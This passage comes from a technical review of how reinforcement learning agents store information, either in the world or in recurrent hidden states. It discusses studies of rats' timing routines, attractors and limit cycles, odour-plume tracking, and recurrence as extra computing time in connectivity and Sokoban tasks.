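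A bit stored in the world can serve the same function as a bit stored in a hidden state, but the agent learns to use it differently. Writing to the world is an action, so the agent must try it and find that it leads to reward several steps later. In a recurrent controller, gradients can adjust the memory update directly.

### How long can a memoryless agent wait?

Suppose an agent earns a reward for leaving a room on the tenth step, with a tolerance of two steps either way. If the room always looks the same, a feedforward controller must leave with the same probability p at every step. The probability that it leaves between steps 8 and 12 is

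(1 − p)⁷ − (1 − p)¹²

With p = 0.1, this is 0.478 − 0.282, or about 20 per cent. The best value of p, 0.102, does not do noticeably better.

Now suppose the room has ten cells in a row that all look different. The agent starts in the first cell, moves to the next at each step, and leaves when it sees the tenth, so it always leaves on step 10.

This method limits how long the agent can wait. Suppose the policy is deterministic, and the current observation and action together determine the next observation. Each observation then determines the next one. If the agent sees the same observation twice before leaving, it will repeat the steps in between forever and never leave. An agent that does leave must therefore see a new observation at every step, so with N distinguishable observations it can wait at most N steps.

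The limit can fail if the world changes in ways the agent can't see. In a corridor of 99 identical cells with a door in the hundredth, an agent that walks until it sees the door and then leaves will wait 100 steps, although it sees only two different things. This works because its position depends on how many steps it has taken, even though the agent can't observe that position. The relevant limit is then the number of states of the world, but the agent can act differently only when it sees something different. It couldn't use this corridor to leave after 60 steps, because the 60th cell looks the same as those before it.

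A random policy can also wait longer than N steps, but less precisely. If the agent moves on from each of N cells with probability p per step, and leaves the room from the last one, its average wait is N/p steps. The standard deviation, as a fraction of that average, is

√((1 − p)/N)

With ten cells and p = 0.1, the agent waits 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation rises to almost 100 if there is only one cell and the average wait is the same. An agent with more positions available can therefore time its wait more precisely, which fits the contrast between the 2019 agent, whose gaze could take many positions, and the feedforward agent in the small kitchens of Pednekar and colleagues.

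### Can a visible path replace internal capacity?

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formally define external memory and try to measure how much internal capacity it saves. They define an artifact as an observation, o, that guarantees the agent made a different observation, o′, earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page when she stops and unfolds it when she resumes. If she sees a folded corner, she must have already seen the page unfolded.

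Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns the agent's history H, its record of observations and actions. If H contains m observations, including an artifact and the observation o′ that it guarantees, there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations that is just as useful for predicting the next one:

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof deletes o′ from H to get H′, and then splits the information in H into two parts:

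I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; o′ given H′)

The last term is what o′ adds to H′. H′ still contains the artifact, which reveals the deleted observation o′, so the term is zero. If several artifacts each guarantee a different observation, one can repeat the step to delete more observations.

The proof assumes that an artifact shows *when* o′ occurred, but the definition as worded only requires it to show that o′ occurred. A folded corner, for example, shows that the page was once unfolded but not how long ago. The definition is also easy to satisfy, even by observations that nobody would normally call memory aids. If every episode starts with the same view, any different view counts as an artifact because it guarantees that the agent saw the starting view earlier.

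Martin and colleagues then tested whether visible paths let smaller learners match larger ones. Their agents searched for a goal in a 13 by 13 grid, starting from the same cell each time and earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent saw an image of the nine cells around it. Some versions also had a visible path or set of landmarks.

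The simplest learners estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights per action and counted an agent as having externalised memory if it earned at least as much reward as a larger agent that saw no path. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
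| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights earned about as much reward as an agent with 400 weights did without a visible path. A few pixels of the path were enough to indicate a good action, so the agent didn't need to learn a separate response to each cell.

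Part of this effect comes from how Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights. They cropped the image, so an agent with fewer weights also saw less. The smallest agent, with 16 weights, saw only a 4-by-4-pixel patch in its own cell. About 10 per cent of the background pixels are black, so without a path the patch would be blank in about 0.9¹⁶ = 19 per cent of cells, or 31 of the 169. The agent couldn't tell those cells apart however well it learned.

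Neural networks that all received the full image avoid this problem, and they also benefited from the path, though less. The reward of a network with three layers of 16 units each rose from 3,658 to 4,313.

### Is a path the designer drew a memory?

The shortest path was in the grid before the agent took its first step, so it is more like a road sign than a record of what the agent did. The landmarks also helped, although they don't trace anyone's movements. The random path probably helped in the same way, by making cells easier to tell apart.

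Martin and colleagues defend the word "memory" with three criteria that philosophers have applied to the trails of slime moulds: a memory should be useful for survival, it should be able to change, and some process should select which information is relevant. They acknowledge that the agent can read the fixed paths but not write to them, and suggest that reading may matter more than writing when an agent learns to navigate. That may be right about navigation, but the fixed paths still don't record the agent's own past.

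The word "memory" is also ambiguous here because the experiments measure learnable weights. Weights store what an agent has learned over many episodes, while a hidden state stores what has happened in the current one. A visible path may therefore reduce the number of weights an agent needs without replacing a hidden state. In the load-unload task, by contrast, the designers supplied a blank bit and the agent decided what to write on it during each trial, which fits the ordinary meaning of memory much better.

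The fading trail is the best case for calling the path a memory, because the agent made it. The program drew a line behind the agent as it moved, then gradually erased it. The trail raised the average reward at every agent size. The agent with 256 weights and a trail beat the trail-less agent with 400 weights, which met the criterion for externalised memory. But the trail-less agent with 400 weights happened to do worse than the trail-less agent with 256. The trail raised the 256-weight agent's average reward by 757, with a standard error of about 530, so the difference could be due to chance. The gain at 400 weights was clearer, at 1,205 with a standard error of about 380.

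Even a clear gain wouldn't show that the agent used the trail as a record of its own past, because a trail might help just by marking a route that usually leads to the goal. One could test this by showing each agent another agent's trail. If that helped just as much, the gain would come from the marked route. Martin and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Rats on a treadmill

A feedforward agent has no internal memory, so it has to use the world to keep time. Rats often time intervals by moving, even though their brains have many recurrent connections and could in principle keep time internally.

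In *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019) placed rats on a 90-centimetre treadmill with a reward port at the front. When a trial began, the belt started carrying the rat backwards at 10 centimetres per second. The rat had to wait at least 7 seconds before entering the area near the port, and got the largest reward for entering at exactly 7 seconds. If it entered early, it had to keep running as a penalty.

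After about 15 daily sessions, the rats reliably entered just after 7 seconds. Most of them had learned to start at the front, stay still until the belt carried them to the rear wall, then run straight to the port. The ride could take 7 or 8 seconds, so a rat that ran when it reached the wall would arrive at about the right time. Like the door at the end of the corridor of identical cells, the wall marks the moment to act, so the rat doesn't need to count. The 14 rats, out of 54, that did not develop this routine entered earlier, varied more and made more mistakes.

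This alone doesn't show that the rats needed the routine, since rats that were already better at timing might have been the ones that adopted it. Safaie and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the routine would no longer work.

When the belt's speed varied between 5 and 30 centimetres per second from trial to trial, newly trained rats never learned to wait as long as the original group. They were most likely to enter within a second of the target when the belt ran at 11.5 centimetres per second, which suits the routine. Rats that had already mastered the fixed speed kept using their routine, and their share of correct trials fell by about 19 to 27 percentage points.

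In another version of the task, being in the reward area when a trial began counted as an error. Rats trained under this rule never became as accurate as the original group. Experienced rats that faced the new rule for one session kept following their old path and mostly failed.

Ten rats trained with the belt switched off, and some of them never learned the task. Those that improved ran to the back, moved around there, and then returned to the front. When Safaie and colleagues later switched the belt on for six of these rats, the rats learned no faster than beginners, even though the target was still 7 seconds. If the rats had learned the duration itself, they should have learned faster.

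Any of these changes could have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to the routine. The best evidence comes from comparing two groups of rats with a shorter target of 3.5 seconds. For the first group, the belt ran at its normal speed, so the ride to the rear wall took too long, and the rats' timing was more variable, relative to the target, than in the original task. For the second group, the belt moved twice as fast, so the ride again ended at about the right moment. These rats used the original routine and timed their entries more consistently than the first group. Both groups had the same target, so the difficulty of timing 3.5 seconds internally can't explain the difference. However, the groups were small, with seven and six rats.

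Safaie and colleagues also simulated the task with two reinforcement learning agents. One received its position and whether it had already touched the rear wall, and the other also received the elapsed time. The agent with the clock can stay near the reward for most of the trial, but the other needs the trip to the wall. The rats' routine can therefore do most of what a clock would do, but an agent using it still needs one bit of memory to record whether it has touched the wall, because it passes the same positions on the way out and on the way back. The load-unload cart needed its bit for the same reason.

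### How far does the comparison with rats hold?

Other experiments link timing to movement. In *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, rats judged how long an interval had lasted, and their movements during the interval helped predict their answers, even when the intervals were the same length. We would expect this result if the rats used their movements as a clock, but also if an internal clock drove both the movements and the answers.

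The same question arises on the treadmill. In *Learning a sequence of motor responses to attain reward*, Cos, Rueda-Orozco and colleagues (2013) studied rats that had spent two to three months learning a similar timing task. When the experimenters shortened the treadmill, the rats repeated their old running pattern even though it no longer earned a reward, so they were following a habit rather than aiming at a duration. But a reinforcement learning model of the task reproduced the running pattern when its state included speed and local time, so a motor routine may itself include a way of tracking time.

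*Local or Not Local* (Lalla, Rueda Orozco and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the task that makes this easier to see. The rats rode to the back, ran steadily there for a while, and then accelerated to the front. A rat can tell that its ride is over when it touches a wall, but steady running has no equally obvious end. The rat must use some signal to decide when to accelerate, perhaps from its own strides or from activity in its brain.

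Other experiments give more direct evidence of internal timing. *Rats can estimate their timing accuracy* (CNRS, 2022) reports that rats could estimate the error in their own timing. This suggests an internal representation of time, although a rat might also judge its error from how its movements went. In *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing*, mice waited between two odours, and as a group they moved more as the expected time of the second odour approached. Their running did not account for the recorded sequences of brain activity, and some mice hardly moved. Together with the treadmill results, this suggests that rodents can track time internally but may do so less accurately without a routine to help them, at least over several seconds.

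Deverett and colleagues suggest that animals and artificial agents may arrive at similar timing strategies because they face similar computational constraints. But the comparison is imperfect, because their agent that timed by moving had no internal memory, whereas rats have recurrent brains and also use movement to time. The 8-unit LSTMs in Chronocooked, which seemed to time partly by moving, may be a closer match to rats.

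## What recurrent controllers keep in their hidden state

A recurrent controller can remember a cue without marking its environment. But it updates its hidden state at every step, so the stored information has to survive those updates. An attractor inside the network can protect it, similar to the attractor outside the network that kept the Khepera robot near its cylinder.

### Points, lines and cycles

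The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged:

f(h, o) = h

The GRU unit from the discussion of MemoryChain, h′ = ½h + ½tanh(2h), has two stable fixed points. A small deviation from either one shrinks to about 58 per cent of its size at each step. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because small deviations from it grow by half at each step. The unit can therefore store one bit (which of the two stable points it is at), but it can't store a distance or a duration, because every nonzero value between the stable points drifts to one of them.

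A line attractor can store a quantity. Take a hidden state of two numbers, x and y, with the rule

x′ = x + o, y′ = ½y

When the input o is zero, x stays constant and y shrinks to zero, so the state can rest at any point on the line y = 0. A counter like the one in the 2019 LSTM agent can work by moving the state along such a line at a steady speed. But nothing corrects an error in x. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps.

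A limit cycle is a loop that the state keeps travelling around. Picture a clock hand of length r at angle θ:

r′ = √r, θ′ = θ + 45°

A hand of length 4 shrinks to 2, then 1.41, then 1.19, and a hand that is too short grows, so the length always returns to 1. The angle advances by an eighth of a turn at each step, and nothing corrects it if something pushes it forward or back. The angle can therefore keep time like an oscillator. Controller B in the MemoryChain table also repeats every two steps, but it isn't on a limit cycle because its loop isn't isolated. If it starts at 0.9 instead of 1, it alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 forever.

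### Following an odour plume

Trained networks have many units and constantly receive new observations, so these structures rarely appear so cleanly. Odour tracking is an example. Wind breaks an odour into separate puffs, so an insect flying towards the source often smells nothing. It can't tell from a zero reading whether it is between puffs or has left the plume, or, if it has left, which side the plume is on.

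In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (2023), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks of 64 units on a simulation of this problem. A source in a 12 by 10 metre arena releases puffs at random times. Each puff drifts with the wind at half a metre per second, wanders sideways, and thins as it spreads. Twenty-five times a second, the agent receives the wind velocity relative to its body and the odour concentration at its location, then chooses how much to turn and how fast to move. It has 12 seconds to reach the source. During training, the wind changed direction several times per episode. Singh and colleagues trained 14 networks and analysed the best five.

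The agents' behaviour fell into three modules, depending roughly on how long ago the agent last smelled the odour:

- **Tracking**, with less than half a second between encounters. The agent moves quickly towards the source, either straight through the plume or weaving in and out along its edge.
- **Recovering**, about half a second after losing the plume. The agent makes large, irregular movements, mostly across the wind.
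- **Lost**, usually after more than a second. The agent spirals or swings from side to side, often drifting slowly.

Flying insects also surge upwind when they smell an odour and cast across the wind when they lose it, although they usually widen their casts gradually and don't spiral.

To switch between modules at the right time, an agent needs to track how long ago it last encountered odour. Singh and colleagues found this time in the hidden state, along with the agent's head direction and two running averages, one of odour concentration over about 0.3 seconds and one of how often the agent encountered odour over about 1.9 seconds. The concentration average fitted the network's activity much better, with an R² of 0.91 against 0.59, where 1 is a perfect fit.

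A running average needs only a stable fixed point that the state approaches slowly:

m′ = am + (1 − a)o

With a = 0.92, an observation's influence falls to about a third (1/e) after 12 steps. Most of the timescales that Singh and colleagues measured in the trained networks were 12 steps or shorter, but each network also had at least one of between 56 and 117 steps.

Finding a variable in the hidden state doesn't prove that the agent uses it. As a partial check, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agent's next action. Adding the four variables to the current observation raised the classifier's accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the time since the last encounter was always one of the two most useful inputs. This evidence is only correlational, as it is for the 2019 agent's counter.

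Singh and colleagues looked for fixed points in these networks and found none. While an agent was lost, its hidden state followed a nearly repeating loop, and while the agent was tracking, it traced a funnel shape. Four of the five agents had both structures. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, adds that the hidden state took longer to enter the "lost" region after the agent left the plume than to enter the "tracking" region after the agent found it. This delay makes sense if most gaps in the odour are short, since an agent that gave up at every gap would keep abandoning a good course. Flies have a similar delay, taking about twice as long to begin casting as to begin surging.

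### How much history is enough?

Singh and colleagues also trained feedforward networks that received only the latest 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 observations, so they had no memory of anything earlier. The recurrent networks reached the source more often in every type of plume, and their advantage was largest when the wind changed direction. Longer windows helped the feedforward networks most in the harder plumes. Singh and colleagues conclude that half a second of memory or less may be enough in a steady wind, but shifting winds require more.

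In a steady wind, the source is always upwind, so an agent that smells the odour can work out the right direction from its current observation. After the wind shifts, part of the plume still lies along the old wind direction. The trained agents followed the plume's centreline even when it was at 45 degrees to the current wind. An agent can't locate the centreline from a single whiff, so it has to combine several.

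The longest window was 12 steps, or just under half a second, so we don't know whether a feedforward network with two seconds of history would have matched the recurrent networks. The recurrent networks may have done better because they retained more history, or because they condensed the history into a few useful quantities.

More memory doesn't always help. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, trained recurrent agents to find an odour source in the swirling flow behind a cylinder. They cut the agents' experience into fixed-length segments, which limited how much history the network could learn to use. In one comparison, agents with five-sample segments reached the source in 0.2 per cent of trials, and agents with ten-sample segments reached it in 84.7 per cent. Across a range of flows, success was close to zero below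 about six samples, peaked near ten, and then slowly declined as the segments got longer.

Their explanation is geometric. An agent that has lost the odour sweeps from side to side, and it needs enough memory to complete a few sweeps. But a longer memory leads to wider sweeps, which slow its progress. In their model, the average speed with a memory of n samples is proportional to

[ln(n/6) / n^γ]^(1/(1+γ))

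where γ describes how quickly the agent becomes unsure of its heading. With γ = 2, the speed peaks at n = 6√e, or about 9.9. The model doesn't independently predict the threshold of six samples, because the 6 comes from fitting the data. The decline beyond ten may also have a different cause. As the study points out, shorter segments give the learning algorithm more varied data, so agents with long memories may have done worse because they were harder to train.

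### Cycles in mazes and video games

The hidden state of the plume-tracking agents followed a loop only when the agents were lost. Li and colleagues found loops in a wide range of recurrent controllers. They used either PPO or evolutionary search to train plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba on mazes and on Procgen, a set of video games with procedurally generated levels.

Each maze was a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent saw only the nine cells around it. The agent played several episodes in the same maze. When the agent reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start without resetting its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the maze to take a shorter route next time. The Procgen agents also replayed the same level several times.

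After a few episodes, the agent usually settled on a route and repeated it. Its hidden state then traced a closed loop once per episode. In the loops that Li and colleagues checked numerically, the hidden state returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point. When they disturbed the hidden state or the agent's position, the loop generally recovered.

To measure this stability, they ran two copies of the system, one with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the gap δ between them. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average logarithmic change in the gap over K steps:

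λ = (1/(K − 1)) × [log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_{K−1})]

If the gap between the copies shrinks by 10 per cent at every step, λ is about −0.105. A positive λ means the copies drift apart, and a λ near zero means the gap persists. With K = 1,000, λ was negative for the trained networks and positive for untrained ones. Li and colleagues plot these results for a GRU trained by evolutionary search on mazes, and for a GRU and Mamba trained with PPO on the game Jumper.

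They interpret the loops as limit cycles of the agent and its environment together, and suggest that these cycles help explain why recurrent policies are robust and adapt well to new tasks.

### Would any fading memory do the same?

Consider a hidden state that is a single number, with no training and no task:

h′ = ah + u, with |a| < 1

When a is ½ and the input u repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, h soon settles into the cycle 1.067, 0.533, 0.267, 0.133, wherever it starts. If h is disturbed, the error halves at every step, so h returns to the cycle. The Lyapunov indicator is about log ½, or −0.69. This system passes all three tests because it forms a closed loop, recovers from disturbances and has a negative indicator.

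The indicator would be just as negative with a constant input, where h would settle at a fixed point, or with a random input, where h would never repeat. A negative value therefore shows that the system contracts, so copies given the same input converge, but it doesn't show a cycle, which comes from the repeating input.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every update multiplies distances by at most c, where c < 1, and the input repeats every T steps, then one period multiplies distances by at most c^T. Exactly one state then returns to itself after T steps, and every other state in the contracting region converges to its cycle. In their experiments, the agent returns to the same start and takes the same route, so its observations repeat, and the hidden state must settle into a loop if the network is contracting.

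The untrained networks diverged, so training could still be responsible for the contraction. But whether an untrained network diverges depends on the size of its initial weights. Singh and colleagues started with weights that made small disturbances around zero die out, and training made some of these disturbances grow.

Li and colleagues argue that the resets alone don't explain the loops, because the agent also had to learn a route it could repeat. They started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states, repeatedly fed it the recorded observations from one route, and checked which loops would produce the actions needed to follow that route. Most of the stable loops did not produce those actions. They call these loops "ghost orbits" because an agent on one would leave the route and stop receiving the observations that sustain the loop.

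No loops in the untrained networks passed the check, but this is weak evidence, because a network choosing at random among four moves would match a ten-step route only about once in a million tries. The check mostly confirms that the trained network has learned the route.

The number of ghost orbits is more informative. In h′ = ah + u, a repeating input always leads to the same cycle, so the starting state eventually stops mattering. The trained GRU settled into many different cycles under the same input, so its cycle can store information about what happened earlier, much as the GRU unit with two fixed points stores a bit. However, the random starting states may include many that the agent would never reach in play.

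Li and colleagues also compared the loops for thousands of routes and found that similar routes had loops with nearby centres. For Mamba on mazes, the distance between two loops had a correlation of 0.95 with the distance between their routes. Some of this correlation could again come from the input. In the one-number system, the centre of the cycle is the average input divided by 1 − a, so routes with similar observations automatically have cycles with similar centres. Their control used random hidden states adjusted to produce the right actions, which doesn't rule this out. A better control would feed the same observations to an untrained network that contracts.

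The best evidence that the hidden state stores something useful comes from copying it between agents. An agent in a new maze normally explores for about 250 steps before it settles on a good route. Li and colleagues took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled and gave it to an agent at the start of the same maze, which then settled in about 50 steps. The second agent kept this advantage when they preserved only the directions in the hidden state that best matched the shape of the route and randomised the rest, but lost it when they randomised only those directions. So the hidden state contains information about the route and the agent uses it, whether or not we call the loop a limit cycle.

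In two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, disturbed hidden states took much longer to settle. Li and colleagues attribute this to moving enemies and prey, which keep the observations from repeating. Non-repeating observations alone can't explain the delay, because two copies of a contracting system converge under any shared input. Either the networks contracted less in these games, or the disturbed agents acted differently and so received different observations.

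All these tasks were episodic, and Li and colleagues say that other tasks may lead to fixed points or chaos instead. The plume tracker suggests that loops can also form without repeated episodes. A lost agent that spirals in a steady wind feels the wind from each side in turn, so its own movement can supply the repeating input.

### What a feedforward controller misses

Comparing controllers with and without a hidden state shows which parts of a task depend on it. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, modelled an experiment in which rats ran through a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the north or south end, passes cues that mark which end it is, and later turns left or right. The reward is always to the agent's right under one rule and always in the same place under the other, so only the second rule makes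 the correct turn depend on where the agent started. Both controllers had a separate output for each rule, so they didn't have to remember which rule applied.

The agent saw only the squares just around it, so the cues were out of sight by the time it reached the junction. A GRU learned both rules. A feedforward controller learned to turn right every time, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting point. It did the same with wider views of five or seven squares, and learned both rules only when it could see the whole maze.

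The GRU also coped with corridors longer than any in training, so it seems to hold the cue for as long as the task requires, unlike controller B in MemoryChain. It still scored above 60 per cent when Pedamonti and colleagues removed the cues 90 per cent of the time, but turning right every time would score 75 per cent if the four combinations are equally common, and the GRU defaulted to turning right when it received few cues.

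A frozen GRU did not learn all the tasks, unlike the frozen LSTM that learned interval timing in 2019, possibly because it had to keep two cues distinguishable all the way down a corridor. When Pedamonti and colleagues trained the GRU with the whole maze in view, it came to rely on seeing the cues and failed when they were gone. A controller with memory may not learn to use that memory if training never requires it.

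*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) compares controllers in a task where even the current image is hard to interpret. The agent searches for food in a 3D world built on the video game Doom. Its satiety, a number from 0 to 100, falls steadily, and the agent dies at zero. The reward at each frame equals the current satiety. Ten kinds of object raise or lower satiety by different amounts. In the easiest version, nourishing objects look like red apples and harmful ones like blue apples. In the hardest, each kind appears as photographs from one category of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection.

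The four controllers were a feedforward network and a GRU, each with and without satiety as an extra input. The GRU agents outlived the feedforward agents on every version of the task. With apples, the two were equally good at choosing food, so the GRU must have helped in some other way. With photographs, the GRU agents also chose better food, probably because they could combine several views of an object as they approached it. In this version, the feedforward agents survived for no more than a few hundred frames, while an agent that did nothing would survive for 200. The standard GRU networks had wider layers than the feedforward networks (128 units against 32), but widening the feedforward layers barely helped.

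The GRU agents kept track of their own satiety even without the extra input. Satiety helped predict their value estimates, but not those of the feedforward agents without the input. The feedforward agents' estimates mostly reflected how soon they would next eat.

But the GRU agents didn't seem to use this information to plan their meals. Agents that received satiety as an input often paused in front of food until they were hungry enough to benefit from all of it. GRU agents without the input wasted more food than feedforward agents did. This may be partly because they were better at finding food and so were full more often. Sokoloski and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why agents wasted more food on the easier versions. Still, we can't assume that an agent uses all the information we can find in its hidden state.

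It also matters whether an agent was given the information in its hidden state or had to work it out. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) could tell from the internal activity of foraging agents whether their energy was low, even after removing the explicit energy variables from the analysis. But those agents received their energy level as an input at every step, whereas the GRU agents of Sokoloski and colleagues had to work theirs out from what they had eaten.

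### A memory built in advance

In all of these studies, training shaped the hidden state. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, instead gave their agent a memory with fixed weights and trained only the layers around it. The memory begins with a set of units that each follow the one-number rule from above, with different rates of decay s:

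F′ = e^(−s)F + input

After a brief pulse, some of these units fade quickly and others slowly. A fixed layer then combines them into new units, each most active at a particular delay after the pulse. The standard version had eight of these, with peaks spaced logarithmically between 1 and 1,000 steps, each about 2.7 times later than the one before. Later units also respond for longer, in proportion to their delay, so the memory has the same relative precision at every timescale.

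With this spacing, doubling all the times in a trial moves the pattern of activity along the series without changing its shape, because log(2t) = log 2 + log t. A task with long intervals is therefore about as hard to learn as the same task with short ones.

Kabir and colleagues tested this on tasks such as judging whether an interval was short or long. In one task, the intervals ranged from 30–48 steps in the fastest version to 300–480 in the slowest. Agents with the built-in memory learned at about the same speed in each version, but the LSTM's learning speed depended on the timescale. On an interval-reproduction task based on the 2019 study, agents with the built-in memory improved at all intervals together, while the LSTM learned quickly only at the short ones. They say the LSTM might have learned the longer intervals with much more training, which would fit its success in the 2019 study.

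The agent can also transfer what it has learned to a new timescale without further training. Kabir and colleagues made this possible by adding convolution and pooling, which detect a pattern wherever it appears in the series of units. After training at one speed, the agent performed perfectly when the whole task ran two or four times more slowly. A plain recurrent network failed this test.

The built-in memory works only for times within its range and is less accurate near the ends of that range. Pooling also makes the agent respond identically to a trial and to the same trial at half speed, so it can't learn a task in which the right answer depends on the absolute duration.

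Kabir and colleagues also removed the fixed layer, leaving only the fading units, and the agent learned less well. The fixed layer only computes weighted sums of those units, so it adds no information, but it affects how easily the trained layers can read the elapsed time.

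## Recurrence as extra computing time

Recurrence can help an agent even when it has nothing to remember. A feedforward network, such as a transformer, passes each observation through a fixed number of layers before producing an output. A recurrent network can apply the same layers to the same observation many times, so it can learn procedures that need more steps than a feedforward network has layers.

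### Following a shape pixel by pixel

Deciding whether two pixels belong to the same shape is a simple example. One missing pixel can cut a thin line in two, and it could be anywhere along the line, so no small part of the image is enough to tell whether two pixels are connected. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used this problem to show the limits of early neural networks whose units each took input from only a few pixels.

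Larsen and Druckmann (2022), in *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*, studied a version in which the network must find everything connected to the edge of a 15 by 15 pixel image. Each pixel is on or off, and an "on" pixel counts as connected if a path of "on" pixels leads from it to the edge, moving up, down, left or right.

One efficient method is tag propagation, which the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. Start by tagging every "on" pixel at the edge. At each step, tag every "on" pixel that has a tagged neighbour, and stop when nothing changes. In this small grid, dots are "off" pixels, and the numbers give the step at which each "on" pixel gets its tag:

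| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | 0 | · | · | · |
| B | · | 1 | 2 | 3 | · |
| C | · | · | · | 4 | · |
| D | · | × | · | 5 | · |
| E | · | · | · | · | · |

The "on" pixel at D2, marked ×, never gets a tag because no path reaches it. If B3 were off, D4 would not get one either, although nothing near D4 would have changed.

A pixel whose shortest path to the edge is d moves long gets its tag on step d. To compare two particular pixels, we can start a single tag at one of them and see whether it reaches the other, which takes one step for each move on the shortest path between them. A path that spirals in to the centre of a 15 by 15 image can take nearly 100 steps.

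A recurrent network can do this with one unit per pixel. Let x be +1 for a tagged pixel and −1 for an untagged one, and let I be +1 for "on" and −1 for "off". Each unit follows

x′ = tanh(β(w × sum of the four neighbours' x + αI + b))

With w = 1, α = 4 and b = −1, an "on" pixel with one tagged neighbour receives −2 + 4 − 1 = 1, so it gets a tag. An "on" pixel with no tagged neighbours receives −4 + 4 − 1 = −1, and an "off" pixel with four tagged neighbours receives 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so neither gets a tag. A large β pushes the results close to +1 or −1. The same values of w, α and b work for every pixel except those at the edge, whose units have fewer neighbours and need slightly different values.

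### What feedforward networks learn instead

Larsen and Druckmann trained feedforward networks with up to 30 layers. For each depth, they searched for good training settings, trained 50 networks and kept the best. They compared each best network with tag propagation that stopped after as many steps as the network had layers.

The two-layer feedforward network mislabelled 3.54 per cent of pixels, while two steps of tag propagation mislabelled 13.1 per cent. That is little better than calling every pixel unconnected, which would mislabel 15.9 per cent.

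The two methods also make different mistakes. When tag propagation stops early, it misses distant connected pixels, but it never marks an unconnected pixel as connected. The feedforward networks made both kinds of mistake, even with 20 or more layers. The best one, with 25 layers, misclassified 1.63 per cent of the connected pixels and 7.14 per cent of the unconnected "on" pixels. It had evidently learned some other algorithm, which Larsen and Druckmann did not identify.

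In another version, every layer received the original image, so the network could have solved the task almost perfectly by carrying out one step of tag propagation in each layer. Training did not produce this solution, and the best of these networks still mislabelled 2.10 per cent of connected pixels and 4.63 per cent of unconnected "on" pixels.

Making the network recurrent, by using the same weights in every layer, did not help by itself. These networks mislabelled 17 to 25 per cent of the unconnected "on" pixels. Recurrent networks succeeded only when each unit took input only from nearby units, either those in a 5 by 5 square or its four immediate neighbours. These local networks did as well as tag propagation when they had 25 or 30 steps, but with 10 or 15 steps they made errors like those of the feedforward networks. The same architecture therefore seems to learn different algorithms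 depending on how many steps it has, with the change at about 20. The evidence is the pattern of errors, since nobody traced the algorithm in the trained weights.

The feedforward network does better when time is short. After five steps, tag propagation missed 63.52 per cent of connected pixels, while a hybrid missed 7.28 per cent. The hybrid used a two-layer feedforward network's answer until step 20 and the recurrent network's answer after that.

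Tim Kietzmann, who reviewed the study, doubted that such a narrow task could reveal much about recurrence in general, according to PLOS Computational Biology's *Peer Review History*. He also asked for a comparison with the U-Net, a feedforward network designed to divide images into regions. The largest U-Net that Larsen and Druckmann then tried mislabelled only about 0.01 per cent of "on" pixels, but it had 126 times as many units as the tag propagation network. Recurrence therefore saves units at this image size, but the task can be done without it.

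The advantage was also less clear when the network had to make a decision. In a foraging task, an animal should run for food only if it can get there before its competitors. One tag can spread from the animal and another from the competitors, and the animal should run if its own tag reaches the food first. Recurrent networks learned to spread these tags almost perfectly, but the recurrent network that used the tags to decide was right only 90.2 per cent of the time. A much larger feedforward network that learned the whole task at once was right 93.86 per cent of the time.

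### Sokoban and thinking time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible, so the best move depends only on the current observation, but finding it may require looking many moves ahead.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network called a DRC on this game. Its hidden state is a grid that matches the board, and each square's state depends mostly on the squares around it, much as in tag propagation. In the main version, three recurrent layers run three times before every move. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so the network can continue unfinished computation.

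This network solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 per cent for a ResNet, a large feedforward network. An LSTM without the grid layout solved only 74 per cent, so here too recurrence wasn't enough without local connections.

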